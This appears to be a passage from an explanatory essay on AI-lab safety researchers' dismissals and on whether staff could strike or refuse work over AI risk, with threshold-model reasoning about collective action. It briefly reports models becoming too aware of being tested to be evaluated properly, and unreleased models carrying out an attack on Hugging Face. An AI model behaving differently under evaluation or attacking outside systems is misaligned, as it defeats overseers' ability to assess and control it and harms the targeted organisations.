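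The two accounts conflict less than they first appear to. The researchers accept that Balesni shared documents with outsiders and that Wang opened an email she should not have seen. They dispute whether the company had allowed the sharing and whether an accident deserved dismissal. Their version is much more detailed, but they had an obvious interest in how they told it. OpenAI may have had good reasons that it could not publish, but outsiders cannot judge them. The evidence does not fully support Balesni's conclusion that OpenAI fired them for putting safety above its short-term interests.

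Korbak and colleagues said the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. They are not neutral witnesses, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff. In September, before the dismissals, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam warned under his own name that models were becoming too aware of being tested for anyone to evaluate them properly. In November, insiders described similar worries to Axios anonymously, so employees had not stopped talking. The insiders' anonymity is consistent with greater fear, but people often speak anonymously about unreleased products, and some of the insiders worked elsewhere.

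The three researchers had not refused any work, but their case is relevant to anyone considering a refusal. An evaluator who declines to approve a model needs to be able to explain the decision to someone outside the company, because otherwise managers can describe the tests differently. If staff do not know which conversations with outside evaluators are allowed, a manager who resents a refusal may be able to punish it as a breach of confidentiality. The researchers asked OpenAI to set clear rules for working with outside safety organisations. Such rules would protect both the staff and the company's secrets.

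If researchers at several labs wanted to refuse to build models whose reasoning people cannot read, they would first need to agree on how readable a model's reasoning must be. Balesni was trying to negotiate much the same standard between companies, which he said required extensive contact with people outside OpenAI. Organisers of a joint refusal would need similar contact without his official role, so they would be wise to discuss only demands and dates, not technical details.

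Fear can also prevent a stoppage without changing anyone's opinion. In Mark Granovetter's example, 100 people have thresholds from 0 to 99 for how many others must join before they do, and all of them end up joining. If a few dismissals made everyone wait for one more colleague, nobody would go first, so nobody would stop work. Even a conditional pledge would fail, because the most cautious person would need 100 others and there are only 99. Without that person, the next most cautious would also be one short, and so on until nobody was left.

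No walkout is known to have followed the dismissals. The three safety researchers ended their letter with "OpenAI is nothing without its people", which hundreds of employees had posted in 2023 when they wanted Altman back. The researchers evidently could not win the same support, though their colleagues also had far less to gain from backing them.

### No strike so far

As of early December 2026, researchers at frontier labs are not known to have held any strike or walkout over the danger of AI. Individuals may have quietly declined tasks or changed teams, but a stoppage large enough to delay a model would be hard to hide because these companies' internal arguments so often reach the press.

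The one reported strike vote was over unfair labour practices, not AI safety. In September, about 14,000 security guards at the California offices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Salesforce authorised a strike. The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026) reports that the guards work for contractors such as Allied Universal, not for the technology companies. Still, their vote shows that people with much less bargaining power than AI researchers can organise across several companies at once with the help of an established union.

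Managers, not strikers, have made all the known decisions to stop training, including Anthropic's delay of its next model. This makes strikes harder to organise, because cautious employees can hope their leaders will pause again when necessary. But some have begun to lose that hope. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that multiple employees said executives were out of touch with how serious the risks had become.

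Besides a halt to training, staff were debating the milder step of never releasing the most powerful models to the public. This might be easier to win, since a lab could still use the models for its own research. But it would leave much of the danger in place. Unreleased models carried out the attack on Hugging Face, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". Researchers who refused only to help with public releases could therefore get everything they asked for while their lab used its most dangerous models to build stronger ones.
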